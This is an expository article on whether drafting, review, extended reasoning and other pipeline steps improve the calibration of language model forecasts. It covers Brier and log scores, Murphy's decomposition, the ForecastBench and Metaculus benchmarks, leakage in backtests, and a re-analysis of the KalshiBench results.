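# Does drafting, review and extra reasoning make language model forecasts better calibrated?

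## Calibration and the steps of a language model forecast

A large language model is a program that learns from a large amount of text how to continue a piece of text. Anyone can ask it a question about the future and get a probability, such as a 70% chance that a bill passes. Human forecasting is often slow and expensive and works only in some fields, as Karger, Chen and colleagues point out in *ForecastBench* (2024), which is why researchers became interested in model forecasts.

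Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. When a model is well calibrated, about 70% of the events to which it gives a 70% probability happen. A model is overconfident if only 70% of its "90%" events happen, and a ministry that relied on its forecasts would see its plans fail more often than it expected.

The builders of most forecasting systems now have the model search the news, write out its reasoning and criticise its own draft before they average several answers and adjust the result. Each step takes time and money, and may move the probabilities closer to or further from the frequencies with which the predicted events happen. A step can also make forecasts more accurate but worse calibrated.

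### One question through all the steps

A forecasting question concerns a future event and comes with rules for settling it. In early 2026, the online forecasting platform Metaculus held a tournament for forecasting programs, or bots. One question was whether OpenAI would file an S-1, the registration document for a stock market listing, with the US securities regulator before March 15. Bots received the question along with some background, the criteria for a yes, and the fine print. Other questions call for a date or a quantity, such as when OpenAI would announce GPT-5 or how many spacecraft would land on the moon in 2025 (Yuan, Ding and Vlachos, 2025, *Introducing FORECAST*).

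In the simplest procedure, the immediate forecast, the model reads the question and returns a probability without writing any reasoning first. Suppose it returns 10%. The model bases that number on what it learned in training, which ended months before the question opened.

To fill the gap, a retrieval program finds recent documents and gives them to the model before it forecasts. Metaculus' own bots get theirs from AskNews, a news search service, and a summary goes into the prompt as the work of a "research assistant". If the documents report that OpenAI has started talking to banks about a listing, the model might raise its forecast from 10% to 25%.

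The next step is the chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes before its answer. The Metaculus prompt tells the model that it is a professional forecaster at a job interview and has it write four things before its forecast: the time left, the outcome if nothing changes, a scenario that ends in No, and a scenario that ends in Yes. The prompt then adds a reminder that good forecasters put extra weight on the status quo, because the world mostly changes slowly. For the S-1 question, the status quo is that no filing exists, so the model might lower its forecast from 25% to 12%. That drop could come from the reasoning or from the prompt's advice to favor the status quo.

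In a review, a model goes over a finished forecast, its own or another model's, and may revise it. The reviewing model might point out that companies can first submit a draft to the regulator confidentially, and that the draft may not count under the fine print. It then lowers the forecast to 8%.

The system can also run the whole procedure several times, or with several models, and combine the answers into one forecast, called an ensemble. Five runs might give 5%, 6%, 8%, 12% and 20%, with a median of 8% and a mean of about 10%. The highest-ranked open-source bot in the spring tournament, nostreambot, takes the median forecast of models from several companies. Its developer included xAI's Grok because Grok's forecasts correlate only weakly with those of the other models.

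Recalibration is the last step and uses no new information about OpenAI. It adjusts the stated probability with a formula fitted to past forecasts and outcomes. If events forecast at 8% have happened 4% of the time, the formula changes 8% to 4%. According to Metaculus' *FutureEval*, a mid-2026 summary of its research on bots, most tournament winners average several forecasts, recalibrate them and keep them between a minimum and a maximum.

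Real systems repeat these steps and change their order. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026) describes the company Cassi AI's system, which generates sub-questions and search queries, retrieves documents, filters them for relevance and recency, and collects forecasts from several models. Another model then analyses those models' reasoning and produces the final number, so the review comes after the ensemble and partly replaces the averaging.

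*Two Heads Are Better Than One* (Peng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) defines a forecaster as a model version together with its prompt and the information it has. By that definition, each step in the S-1 forecast is a separate forecaster, including the steps that gave 10% and 25%. Researchers can then give every step the same questions and compare the scores. A single question can't show which step forecasts better, because if OpenAI files nothing, 4% will score better than 25% even though 25% may have been the right forecast in January.

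### The scores

The oldest score in common use comes from weather forecasting. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, was looking for a scale of goodness that meteorologists could agree on. For N yes-no questions, with f as the forecast and o as the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no), the modern form is:

Brier score = (1/N) Σ (f − o)²

Lower is better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one that gives 0.5 to everything scores 0.25.

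The log score of a forecast is the natural logarithm of the probability p that it gave to what then happened:

log score = ln p

The logarithmic score is 0 for a certain and correct forecast and negative for everything else, so higher is better. It penalizes confident errors far more than the Brier score does. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* compares a forecast of 99% with one of 99.9%. If the event happens, the 99.9% forecast scores 0.009 higher. If it does not, the 99.9% forecast scores −6.9 and the 99% forecast −4.6. Metaculus accepts only forecasts between 0.1% and 99.9%, which limits the penalty.

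Both are proper scoring rules, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting its true probability. Some sensible-looking rules lack this property. For example, suppose a forecast's score is the probability it gave to what happened, and the question is whether a fair die will show a six. An honest forecast of 17% would average 0.72, while a dishonest 5% would average 0.80. Under the log score, the honest forecast does better, averaging −0.45 against −0.54 for the dishonest one.

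Expected calibration error, or ECE, looks at calibration alone. Peng and colleagues sort forecasts into ten groups of equal width, from 0–0.1 up to 0.9–1. For each group k, with nₖ forecasts in it, they take the average forecast pₖ and the share of events that happened, yₖ:

ECE = Σ (nₖ/N) × |pₖ − yₖ|

ECE is easy to read, since 0.10 means that the probabilities are off by ten percentage points on average, but it has weaknesses. Opposite errors inside a group cancel. Suppose half the events forecast at 0.7 are elections that turn out as forecast 90% of the time, and the other half are football matches that do so 50% of the time. The gap is then zero. Small groups also produce gaps by chance. If ten tosses of a fair coin are each given a 0.5 probability of heads, the share of heads will still differ from 0.5 by at least 0.1 about three times in four. ECE is also not a proper scoring rule.

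### A hundred questions, two forecasters

Two forecasters answer the same 100 questions, of which 40 resolve yes. Forecaster A gives every question a probability of 0.4. Forecaster B gives 0.9 to 50 questions, of which 35 resolve yes, and 0.1 to the other 50, of which 5 resolve yes.

A is perfectly calibrated, with an ECE of 0, because the events it gives a probability of 0.4 happen 40% of the time. Its Brier score is 0.4 × 0.36 + 0.6 × 0.16 = 0.24. B is overconfident on the first 50 questions, where it forecasts 0.9 but the events happen 70% of the time. It is well calibrated on the other 50, so its ECE is half of 0.2, or 0.10. B's squared error is 0.01 on each of its 80 good calls and 0.81 on each of its 20 bad ones. These add up to 17 over the 100 questions, so its Brier score is 0.17.

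So B is the better forecaster, even though A is better calibrated. A lacks discrimination, the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that do not. Its forecasts therefore do not help anyone choose which of the hundred events to prepare for.

The meteorologist Allan Murphy, in *A New Vector Partition of the Probability Score* (1973), split the Brier score into parts that keep the two qualities separate. With b as the share of all questions that resolve yes:

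Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

reliability = Σ (nₖ/N) × (pₖ − yₖ)²

resolution = Σ (nₖ/N) × (yₖ − b)²

uncertainty = b × (1 − b)

Despite its name, reliability here is an error, the squared counterpart of ECE, so lower is better. Resolution measures discrimination and grows as the groups' frequencies move away from the overall frequency. Uncertainty depends only on the questions, so no forecaster can change it. The equation holds exactly when all forecasts in a group are the same number, and only approximately when they differ, as with 0.71 and 0.79.

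| | A | B | B, with 0.9 changed to 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | 0 | 0.02 | 0 |
| Resolution | 0 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Uncertainty | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Brier score | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| ECE | 0 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Log score (average) | −0.67 | −0.54 | −0.47 |

The last column shows B after recalibration. Its Brier score falls from 0.17 to 0.15, and this drop of 0.02 equals its original reliability term. *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* computes both terms from differences like this one. Reliability is the Brier score of the original forecasts minus the score after recalibration (0.17 − 0.15 = 0.02), and resolution is the score from always forecasting the overall frequency minus the score after recalibration (0.24 − 0.15 = 0.09).

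Reliability is also easier to repair than resolution. Zhu and Ebert observe in their notes on verifying weather forecasts that reliability can in principle always be corrected statistically, while resolution cannot. A formula can turn every 0.9 into 0.7, but it can't identify which 15 of the 50 events will fail to happen. For that, the forecaster needs better information or better use of it. A step that improves discrimination but worsens calibration may therefore still be worthwhile, provided someone recalibrates the forecasts afterwards.

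The choice of score can also change which forecaster ranks higher. If B had given 0.99 instead of 0.9, its Brier score would be 0.19, still much better than A's, but its log score would be −0.86, much worse than A's −0.67.

Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026), in *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, applied Murphy's split to five ways of organising one model, Claude Opus 4.6, on 100 yes-no questions from the prediction market Polymarket, with web search switched off. In one arrangement, three copies of the model answered separately and the program averaged their forecasts. In another, a debate, three copies read each other's answers and revised their own over two rounds. Averaging scored 0.159 and debate 0.170. Reliability was 0.020 in both, so the copies had not become more overconfident by debating. The whole difference was in resolution, which was 0.110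 for averaging and 0.100 for debate, and recalibrating both sets of forecasts would not have removed it. With about ten questions in each group, the result does little more than illustrate the method. The two researchers estimate that confirming a gap of that size would take roughly 2,000 questions or more.

### Four faults that can replace one another

A forecaster can be badly calibrated in different ways, and a step that removes one fault may bring in another. Return to B's two groups, where events happen 70% and 10% of the time, and move each forecast 0.08 away from the right number:

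| Fault | Forecast on the first 50 | Forecast on the other 50 | Average forecast | ECE | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.150 | −0.47 |
| Too extreme | 0.78 | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.08 | 0.156 | −0.52 |
| Too timid | 0.62 | 0.18 | 0.40 | 0.08 | 0.156 | −0.49 |
| Lean towards yes | 0.78 | 0.18 | 0.48 | 0.08 | 0.156 | −0.49 |
| Lean towards no | 0.62 | 0.02 | 0.32 | 0.08 | 0.156 | −0.52 |

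All the faulty forecasters have the same ECE and the same Brier score. Suppose a model's immediate forecasts are too extreme and a round of self-criticism makes them too timid by the same amount. Both scores stay the same, so a researcher who reports only these two will conclude that the review did nothing. The log score changes a little, mainly because it heavily penalizes a forecast of 0.02 for events that happen one time in ten. The change becomes clear when one checks whether the forecasts in each group are above or below the observed frequency.

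Overconfidence usually means giving probabilities that are too extreme, and underconfidence means giving probabilities too close to 50%. According to Yuan and colleagues, confident mistakes lead to expensive decisions, while hesitant forecasts that turn out right erode trust in the model. A logarithmic score penalizes overconfidence more than an equal amount of underconfidence. For example, Metaculus' baseline score rescales the log score so that 50% earns 0 points and certainty about the right answer earns 100. A forecaster who believes 80% can expect 28 points for reporting 80%, 24 for reporting 70% and 21 for reporting 90%. Under the Brier score, either deviation raises the expected penalty by 0.01.

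A lean towards yes or no shows up in the average forecast. If a model's probabilities average 0.48 on questions of which 40% resolve yes, it leans towards yes. Forecaster B, with an average forecast of 0.5, also leans somewhat towards yes, so "overconfident" describes only part of its error. Prompts can easily create a lean. The status quo reminder in the Metaculus prompt pushes forecasts towards no on the S-1 question, but towards yes on a ForecastBench question about whether the swimmer Summer McIntosh will still hold a world record in a month. The reminder's effect on a model's overall lean therefore depends on the mix of questions.

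The fourth fault is overconfidence about quantities. Metaculus, for example, asked how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter of 2026. A forecaster answers such a question with a range, such as an interval that should contain the true value with 90% probability. Coverage is the share of true values that fall inside such intervals. If 90% intervals cover only 65% of the true values, they are too narrow, and the forecaster is overconfident about quantities, whatever its record on yes-no questions. Here too, a forecast needs to be informative as well as calibrated, since a range from zero to ten million cars would be safe but useless.

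### The two main benchmarks

ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, gives language models new questions every two weeks about events that haven't happened yet, so the answers can't be in their training data. *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, October 2025) describes rounds of 500 yes-no questions. Half come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms, and the rest are generated by templates from data series such as inflation rates or counts of riots. Models work without tools on the Baseline leaderboard, while any method is allowed on the Tournament leaderboard, including search, fine-tuning and ensembles. Rankings use a Brier score adjusted for question difficulty, because not all forecasters answer the same questions. In the Tournament set-up, the institute's prompts include the market's own forecast, and GPT-4.5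 mostly copied it (the correlation was 0.994), so the calibration of those answers is largely the market's.

In the Metaculus tournaments, now part of a programme called FutureEval, bots by outside developers compete against one another and against professional forecasters. In spring 2026, 173 bots competed on 297 questions. Ten professionals answered 99 of these, and the bots could not see their forecasts. Metaculus also enters dozens of its own bots, which share one prompt and differ mainly in their underlying model. The tournaments include numerical and multiple-choice questions, while ForecastBench has so far used only yes-or-no questions (the institute planned to add questions about quantiles in autumn 2026). Metaculus ranks bots by peer score, which is the average difference between a bot's log score and everyone else's on the same question, times 100. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), the technical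 report on another forecasting system, lists the Metaculus tournaments, ForecastBench and Prophet Arena as the three major live benchmarks. It criticizes some of their questions, such as those on chess ratings or podcast rankings, for having little to do with the fields where people need forecasts.

On both rankings, the best AI systems now perform about as well as the strongest humans. The Forecasting Research Institute could not statistically separate several of them from superforecasters, people with a long record of success in forecasting contests. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Wilson (2026) reports that the leading bots trailed the professionals by 0.26 points per question, a statistically insignificant gap. Neither ranking isolates calibration, because the Brier score and the peer score both mix it with discrimination, the ability to tell events that will happen from those that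 will not. A bot can therefore rise in either ranking while its probabilities move further from the observed frequencies, as long as its discrimination improves enough.

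## What a fair before-and-after test needs

To measure how one step affects calibration, a researcher has to run the same model on the same questions with and without that step. Everything else has to stay the same, including the date from which the model forecasts, the documents it reads and the format of its answer. If the researcher adds a chain of thought and also switches to a newer model or runs a new web search, nobody can tell which change affected the scores.

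Documents are hard to hold fixed because a live search returns different pages from one day to the next, so some datasets store them. FutureSearch, a company that builds forecasting agents, released 1,417 yes-no questions about the last three months of 2025, each with enough stored research for a model to forecast without going online. *WORLDREASONER* (Chi, Chamoun and colleagues, 2026) lets models search a fixed collection of articles, while a program hides everything published after the day the model is forecasting from.

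### Paired scores

Each question then has two scores, and the researcher averages the differences between them. In the S-1 example, the chain of thought lowered the forecast from 25% to 12%. If OpenAI files nothing, the squared error falls from 0.063 to 0.014. If it files, the error rises from 0.563 to 0.774. With f as the forecast before the step, g as the forecast after it and o as the outcome, the change in squared error is:

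(g − o)² − (f − o)² = (g − f) × (g + f − 2o)

Lowering the forecast therefore improves the score on average if the true probability is below 18.5%, the midpoint of the two forecasts. The change in score is at most twice the size of the revision, so a step that makes only small revisions also adds little noise, however hard the questions are.

*Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) shows that comparing two models question by question can reveal a difference that their separate confidence intervals obscure. On about 1,500 settled Polymarket questions, Claude Opus 4.1 had a Brier score of 0.183 (95% confidence interval 0.173 to 0.193), and the newer Opus 4.6 scored 0.192 (0.181 to 0.203). Those intervals overlap heavily, but in the paired comparison the newer model was worse by 0.009, and the interval for that difference excludes zero.

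*AIA Forecaster* uses the same method but notes that resampling the questions does not capture the randomness in a model's answers. Running each version several times helps capture it.

Detecting a small effect still takes many questions. In *Foresight Arena*, Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026) calculate that a forecaster needs about 350 resolved forecasts to have an 80% chance of detecting a true Brier score advantage of 0.02 over the market. An advantage of 0.01 takes roughly four times as many.

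### Leakage

Waiting for events to happen takes months, so many researchers test models on questions that have already resolved. Information about the outcome can then reach the model, which is called leakage.

The choice of questions can give answers away. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, give the example of a 2021 question on whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. A model that knows it is being tested in 2025 can work out that the answer is no, because a yes could not have come before 2026. At least 3.8% of the questions in one dataset they examined, and 10% in another, had a similar flaw.

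Web search is a larger problem, because date filters let later information through. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, took 393 resolved Metaculus questions and used search engines' date filters to look for pages from before each question opened. At least one page contained major information from after that date for 71% of the questions on Google and 81% on DuckDuckGo. At least one page gave the answer outright for 41% on Google and 55% on DuckDuckGo. One article from 2016 had a sidebar that mentioned a North Korean missile launch in December 2023. On 93 questions with a page that gave the answer, the model gpt-oss-120b had a Brier score of 0.24 when it read only clean pages and 0.11 when it read the pages that leaked most.

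A frozen archive avoids this. *Hindcast* (Ye, Dineen and colleagues, 2026) uses a fixed copy of public Reddit posts and shows the model only those written before the forecast date.

The model may also have learned the outcome in training. Developers publish a cutoff date for the training data, but Paleka and colleagues warn that a model may still know about later events. OpenAI gives October 2023 as the cutoff for one version of GPT-4o, but when the prompt stated that the cutoff was November 2023, the model correctly dated a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping to November 15 of that year. This could have been a lucky guess, since newspapers were already discussing a visit in October. Paleka and colleagues recommend leaving a gap of a few months after the stated cutoff.

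Telling a model to ignore information from its training data does not work well. In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave nine models 477 questions, some that resolved before all the models' cutoffs and some that resolved after. Telling the models to use only knowledge from before 2023 closed about half the gap in scores between the two groups of questions.

Their experiment also shows that leakage can distort a comparison even when it affects both versions of a forecast. Without the instruction, a chain of thought improved the models' scores on the newer questions but worsened them on the older ones. This is probably because a model that answers immediately can recall an old outcome, and writing out an argument interferes with that recall. A researcher who tested only the older questions would have concluded that reasoning makes forecasts worse.

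The size of the leak is hard to measure. In WorldReasoner, GPT-5.4 without any tools answered 69.2% of questions correctly, but only 52.7% once Chi and colleagues removed the questions that opened before its cutoff. Memory may not explain the whole drop. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) scored five leading models on ForecastBench questions that all resolved at least 30 days after the models' cutoffs, and four of the five still did significantly better on the earlier questions. A model's training data is a better guide to the world shortly after its cutoff than many months later. To separate this effect from memory, Zhang and Stadie look for a sudden jump in errors exactly at the cutoff, or compare the model with a similar one whose training ended before the questions resolved.

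Even a partial leak distorts calibration. Suppose an honest forecast would be 40%, and half-remembered news moves it halfway to the truth, which is 70% if the event happened and 20% if it did not. The squared error falls by three quarters in both cases. Every event the model puts at 70% then happens, so the model looks underconfident, and the leak can hide a real tendency to overconfidence.

### Base rates

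The base rate is the share of questions that resolve yes. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026) reports a base rate of about 30% on Metaculus and 29.1% among 1,499 questions written by AI. A forecaster that gives every question the base rate as its probability has a Brier score equal to Murphy's uncertainty term, which is 0.24 if 40% of questions resolve yes, 0.21 if 30% do, and 0.05 if 5% do. A score of 0.22 is therefore better than this baseline if 40% of questions resolve yes, but worse if 30% do.

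In the Polymarket test, the four Claude models scored between 0.183 and 0.192. That seems far better than the 0.25 for always answering 50%, but the base rate alone would have scored 0.216. (The baseline has a slight advantage, because nobody knows the exact base rate until the questions resolve.)

Like forecaster A, this baseline is perfectly calibrated, so scoring forecasts on calibration alone can penalize a more useful one. Paleka and colleagues give the example of predicting which of 100 cardinals will become pope. One forecast gives each cardinal a 1% chance. Another gives 10% to each of five favorites, one of whom wins, and 0.5% to each of the rest. The first forecast is better calibrated, even though the second gave the winner a higher chance.

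The main danger in a before-and-after test is a step that moves all forecasts in one direction. Most forecasting questions resolve no, so if a model leans towards yes, a step that lowers every probability will improve its scores even if the model understands the questions no better. To check for this, the researcher can lower all the original forecasts by the same average amount as the step did and score them again. If these score as well as the forecasts made after the step, the step only corrected the model's lean towards yes.

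### KalshiBench

One widely noticed claim about reasoning and calibration comes from a test without these controls. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nel, 2025) introduced KalshiBench, a set of questions from the US prediction market Kalshi. Five models answered 300 of the questions, all of which closed after October 1, 2025. Of these, 121 resolved yes. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest ECE, at 0.120, and GPT-5.2, set to reason at length, had the highest, at 0.395. Nel concludes that extended reasoning makes calibration worse, perhaps because longer reasoning leads a model to collect more arguments for its first guess.

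The comparison can't support that conclusion, because it is between different models. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 come from different companies and differ in their training data and cutoff dates. The prompt also told all five models to write out their thoughts before answering, so none of them forecast without reasoning. GPT-5.2 did write more, using 2.07 million tokens to Claude's 224,000. To learn whether the extra reasoning hurt its forecasts, Nel would have needed to run GPT-5.2 on the same 300 questions with less reasoning.

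The figure of 0.395 may itself also be distorted by the prompt, which asked for a yes or no answer and then for a number from 0 to 100 giving the model's confidence that the answer is "yes". A model that answers no with 90% confidence should write 10, but it could easily write 90.

The following re-analysis of Nel's published tables suggests that GPT-5.2 did that. It answered yes 69 times and no 231 times, and 196 of its 300 answers (65.3%) were right. Only one of its 300 numbers was below 50, so at least 230 of its no answers came with a number that, read as the prompt intended, meant yes or a toss-up. Claude answered no 191 times and gave 177 numbers below 50, so it seems to have mostly followed the instruction.

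The highest numbers show the same pattern. GPT-5.2 gave 104 numbers of about 90 or more (95.9 on average), and only 35 of those events happened. Nel treats this as an accuracy of 33.7%. But another of Nel's tables shows that only 27.7% of the model's answers were wrong when it was more than 90% confident. Both figures can be right if most of those confident answers were "no".

If GPT-5.2 was stating confidence in its own answer, we can check its calibration by comparing that confidence with the share of answers it got right. Its confidence averaged 80.1% and its accuracy was 65.3%, so on this reading it was overconfident by about 15 percentage points. The table gives the same calculation for all five models, counting a number below 50 as confidence in a "no" answer.

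| Model | "No" answers | Numbers below 50 | Average confidence | Accuracy | Difference (points) | Reported ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 191 | 177 | 73.8% | 69.3% | 4.5 | 0.120 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 204 | 42 | 73.7% | 64.3% | 9.4 | 0.284 |
| Kimi-K2 | 211 | 70 | 79.4% | 67.1% | 12.3 | 0.298 |
| GPT-5.2 | 231 | 1 | 80.1% | 65.3% | 14.8 | 0.395 |
| Qwen3-235B | 228 | 117 | 81.7% | 65.7% | 16.0 | 0.297 |

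All five models are still overconfident, and Claude is still the best calibrated. GPT-5.2 is no longer the worst, but its small lead over Qwen3 could be due to chance, since each accuracy figure has a standard error of almost three points. DeepSeek, Kimi-K2 and Qwen3 also answered "no" much more often than they gave a number below 50, so they probably misread the prompt some of the time.

The tables even allow an estimate of GPT-5.2's Brier score under the new reading. With c as the confidence in an answer and r as 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, the score is the average of (c − r)², or:

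average of c² − 2 × average of (c × r) + average of r

The average of c² is about 0.662. Wrong answers made up 34.7% of the total and had an average confidence of 76.9%, so the average of c × r is 0.801 − 0.347 × 0.769 = 0.534. The Brier score is then 0.662 − 1.068 + 0.653, or about 0.25. Nel reports 0.433, far worse than the 0.24 from always forecasting the base rate, but on the new reading GPT-5.2 roughly matches that baseline. As a check, the same method gives about 0.22 for Claude, close to the reported 0.227.

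Only the models' raw answers could prove that this happened. Web searches turn up no correction or reply, and Li, Li and Cong still cited the result without reservation in September 2026. Asking the model only for the probability of yes leaves less room for the mistake. If a researcher also wants a yes or no, it is worth counting, before computing any scores, how often that answer contradicts the probability.

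### Noise in ECE

Even with the right numbers, 300 questions give only a rough measure of calibration. Take a perfectly calibrated forecaster whose 300 forecasts are spread evenly over ten groups. Each group has 30 forecasts, and chance alone will make the share of events that happen differ from the forecast p. The average size of that difference is about:

0.8 × √(p × (1 − p) / 30)

This is 0.07 for forecasts of 45% and 0.03 for forecasts of 5%. Averaged over the ten groups, it gives a perfectly calibrated forecaster an ECE of about 0.06. In a single test, the ECE would usually fall between 0.03 and 0.09.

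| Forecasts | ECE of a perfectly calibrated forecaster |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.10 |
| 300 | 0.06 |
| 1,000 | 0.03 |
| 3,000 | 0.02 |

Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, found in simulations that this upward bias is worst for perfectly calibrated models. When a model is badly calibrated, chance errors partly cancel the real ones. For example, in *The Confidence Trap* (2026), a study of gender bias in language models, the average ECE was 0.263 in samples of 50 and 0.240 in samples of 500, so the small samples added only about 0.02. A step that corrects miscalibration will therefore look less effective than it is, because noise adds more to the score after the step than before it.

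The noise also depends on how widely the forecasts are spread. If a perfectly calibrated forecaster gives all 300 forecasts as 40%, they fall into one group and its expected ECE is only 0.02. If reasoning then helps it distinguish between the questions, its forecasts may spread over all ten groups and stay perfectly calibrated. Its expected ECE will still rise to about 0.06, and the reasoning will seem to have damaged its calibration.

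The choice of groups also matters, because language models tend to give round numbers. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) tested GPT-5.2 on general knowledge questions, and most of the confidences it stated were values such as 90, 95 and 100. Using 20 groups instead of 10 changed its ECE by up to 13%. Roelofs and colleagues get more accurate results from groups that each contain the same number of forecasts, and from a formula that estimates the bias and subtracts it.

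Differences between runs can be as large as the effect being measured. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) ran GPT-5 three times at each of three levels of reasoning effort. The average ECE was 0.078 at low effort, 0.067 at standard and 0.076 at high, while the standard deviation between runs at the same level ranged from 0.010 to 0.027. To judge a difference in ECE, a researcher can draw many random samples of the questions, with repeats, and compute the ECE before and after the step on each sample. If several questions are related, such as those about the same election, the researcher has to sample them together, because one surprise can make all of those forecasts wrong.

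## Answering at once compared with reasoning first

The simplest test of whether reasoning first improves a model's forecasts changes only the prompt. The model answers each question twice, once with just a probability and once after writing out its reasoning. Researchers first ran this comparison in 2024, on models that are now several generations old.

### The first prompt experiments

Halawi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models*, tested 14 models without giving them any news. Each model answered a zero-shot prompt, which simply asks for a forecast, and a scratchpad prompt, which has the model write notes towards one first. The researchers chose the best wording of each kind on 840 older questions and then scored it on 914 questions from after the models' training data ended. These are the Brier scores for the best model in each of five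 families:

| Model | Zero-shot | Scratchpad |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 0.208 | 0.209 |
| Claude 2.1 | 0.220 | 0.215 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.226 | 0.268 |
| Mistral 8x7B | 0.238 | 0.238 |
| Gemini Pro | 0.243 | 0.230 |

The standard errors range from 0.003 to 0.009, so only Llama's change clearly exceeds the noise. After that change, Llama scored worse than a forecaster who always answers 50%. The human crowd scored 0.149.

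Halawi and colleagues also measured calibration, but for this they compared the zero-shot forecasts with their complete system, which searched for news, used a fine-tuned model and combined six forecasts. The system was better calibrated, and most of its remaining error was underconfidence. Its best prompt had the model restate the question, argue for both outcomes, weigh the arguments, give a first forecast and check it for over- or underconfidence. However, the reasoning probably contributed little to the improvement. Without the news and the fine-tuning, the system scored 0.206, barely better than GPT-4's zero-shot 0.208, while the complete system scored 0.179.

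Reasoning can also move most of a model's forecasts in the same direction. Pratt, Blumberg and colleagues (2024), in *Can Language Models Use Forecasting Strategies?*, asked Google's PaLM 2 about events from GleanGen, a play-money prediction market for Google employees. PaLM 2 gave consistently higher probabilities when it had to give a rationale first than when it just answered. Most of the events did not happen, so higher probabilities tended to score worse.

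They also tried longer strategies that help human forecasters, on 78 events that were open on August 1, 2022. The Brier scores show where the strategies went wrong:

| Forecaster | All events | Events that happened | Events that did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2, immediate forecast | 0.122 | 0.341 | 0.050 |
| PaLM 2, arguments for both sides | 0.155 | 0.341 | 0.091 |
| PaLM 2, starting from base rates | 0.156 | 0.455 | 0.053 |
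| PaLM 2, breaking the event into parts | 0.190 | 0.238 | 0.173 |
| GleanGen market | 0.133 | 0.259 | 0.090 |

The effect of breaking events into parts fits a lean towards yes, since it improved scores on the events that happened and worsened them on the rest. A lean towards yes explains the effect of arguing both sides less well, because raising every forecast by the same amount would have improved PaLM 2's score on the events that happened, and that score stayed at 0.341. However, judging by the table, only about 20 of the 78 events happened, so chance could account for some of these results.

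PaLM 2's immediate forecasts averaged 25%, and about a quarter of the events happened. Pratt and colleagues suspected that this match was luck, so they reworded every event as its opposite. For example, "Candidate A becomes president" became "Candidate A does not become president". PaLM 2's forecasts for the opposites averaged only 60%. The two averages should add up to 100% but came to about 86%, which suggests that PaLM 2 gave low probabilities whatever the question was, and that its original average happened to match the outcomes because most events in this market don't happen.

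To correct for the habit, they also scored the two groups of events separately and averaged the results with equal weight. The market beat every version of PaLM 2 on this measure. The measure overcorrects because it is not a proper scoring rule. A forecaster who knows only that a quarter of the events will happen gets the best score by answering 50% every time instead of 25%. The measure therefore rewards the shift that the rationale produced, but the three strategies in the table still did worse on it than the immediate forecast.

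### Thirty-eight prompts

Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025) ran a larger test in *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*. They put 100 ForecastBench questions to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 3.1 405B. The questions resolved in December 2024, after the models' training data ended. The control prompt asked for a probability in a fixed format, and each of the other 37 prompts changed one thing. The chain-of-thought prompt told the model to approach the question step by step and explain its reasoning at each stage.

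The chain of thought moved forecasts further from 50%, with an average distance of 17.2 percentage points compared with 13.4 for the control. These models' average forecast fell slightly, from 45.3% to 43.5%, whereas PaLM 2 tended to raise its probabilities after reasoning.

Accuracy improved a little, if at all. In a simple comparison with the control, the chain of thought lowered the Brier score by 0.016, but this was no longer significant after correcting for the number of prompts tested. In the main analysis, which accounted for differences between questions and models, the gain was 0.011 and also not significant. Two prompts clearly reduced accuracy in both analyses. One told the model to use Bayesian reasoning, starting from a prior probability and updating it. The other told it to propose several answers, evaluate them and select the best.

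Schoenegger and colleagues report accuracy rather than calibration, but their tables allow a rough estimate of it. Let d be a forecast minus 0.5, and let s be +1 if the event happened and −1 if it did not. Then:

Brier score = 0.25 − average of (d × s) + average of d²

The last term grows as forecasts move away from 50%, and the middle term repays the forecaster for moving in the right direction. If someone multiplies every d by a number k, the best possible k is:

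k = average of (d × s) / (2 × average of d²)

A k of 1 means the forecasts are about as far from 50% as they should be. A k of 0.5 means they are overconfident, and halving every distance from 50% would give the best score. The published means and standard deviations give the average of d². The control's Brier score was about 0.22, judging by the models' overall scores and the average difference between the prompts and the control. The first term can then be calculated for each prompt.

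| Prompt | Average distance from 50% (points) | Change in Brier score | Best k |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 13.4 | – | 0.9 |
| Chain of thought | 17.2 | −0.016 | 0.9 |
| Base rate first | 15.9 | −0.016 | 1.0 |
| Bayesian reasoning | 19.9 | +0.025 | 0.5 |
| Propose, evaluate, select | 17.5 | +0.028 | 0.5 |

On this estimate, the chain of thought moved forecasts further from 50% without making them more overconfident, because the forecasts were also more often on the right side of 50%. The two harmful prompts also moved forecasts further from 50%, but put them on the right side little or no more often. The chain of thought and "propose, evaluate, select" differ by only 0.3 points in distance from 50%, so that measure alone cannot distinguish them.

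The small fall in the average forecast explains only part of the improvement from chain-of-thought reasoning. Even if only 30% of the questions resolved yes, lowering every control forecast by 1.8 percentage points would have improved the Brier score by only 0.005.

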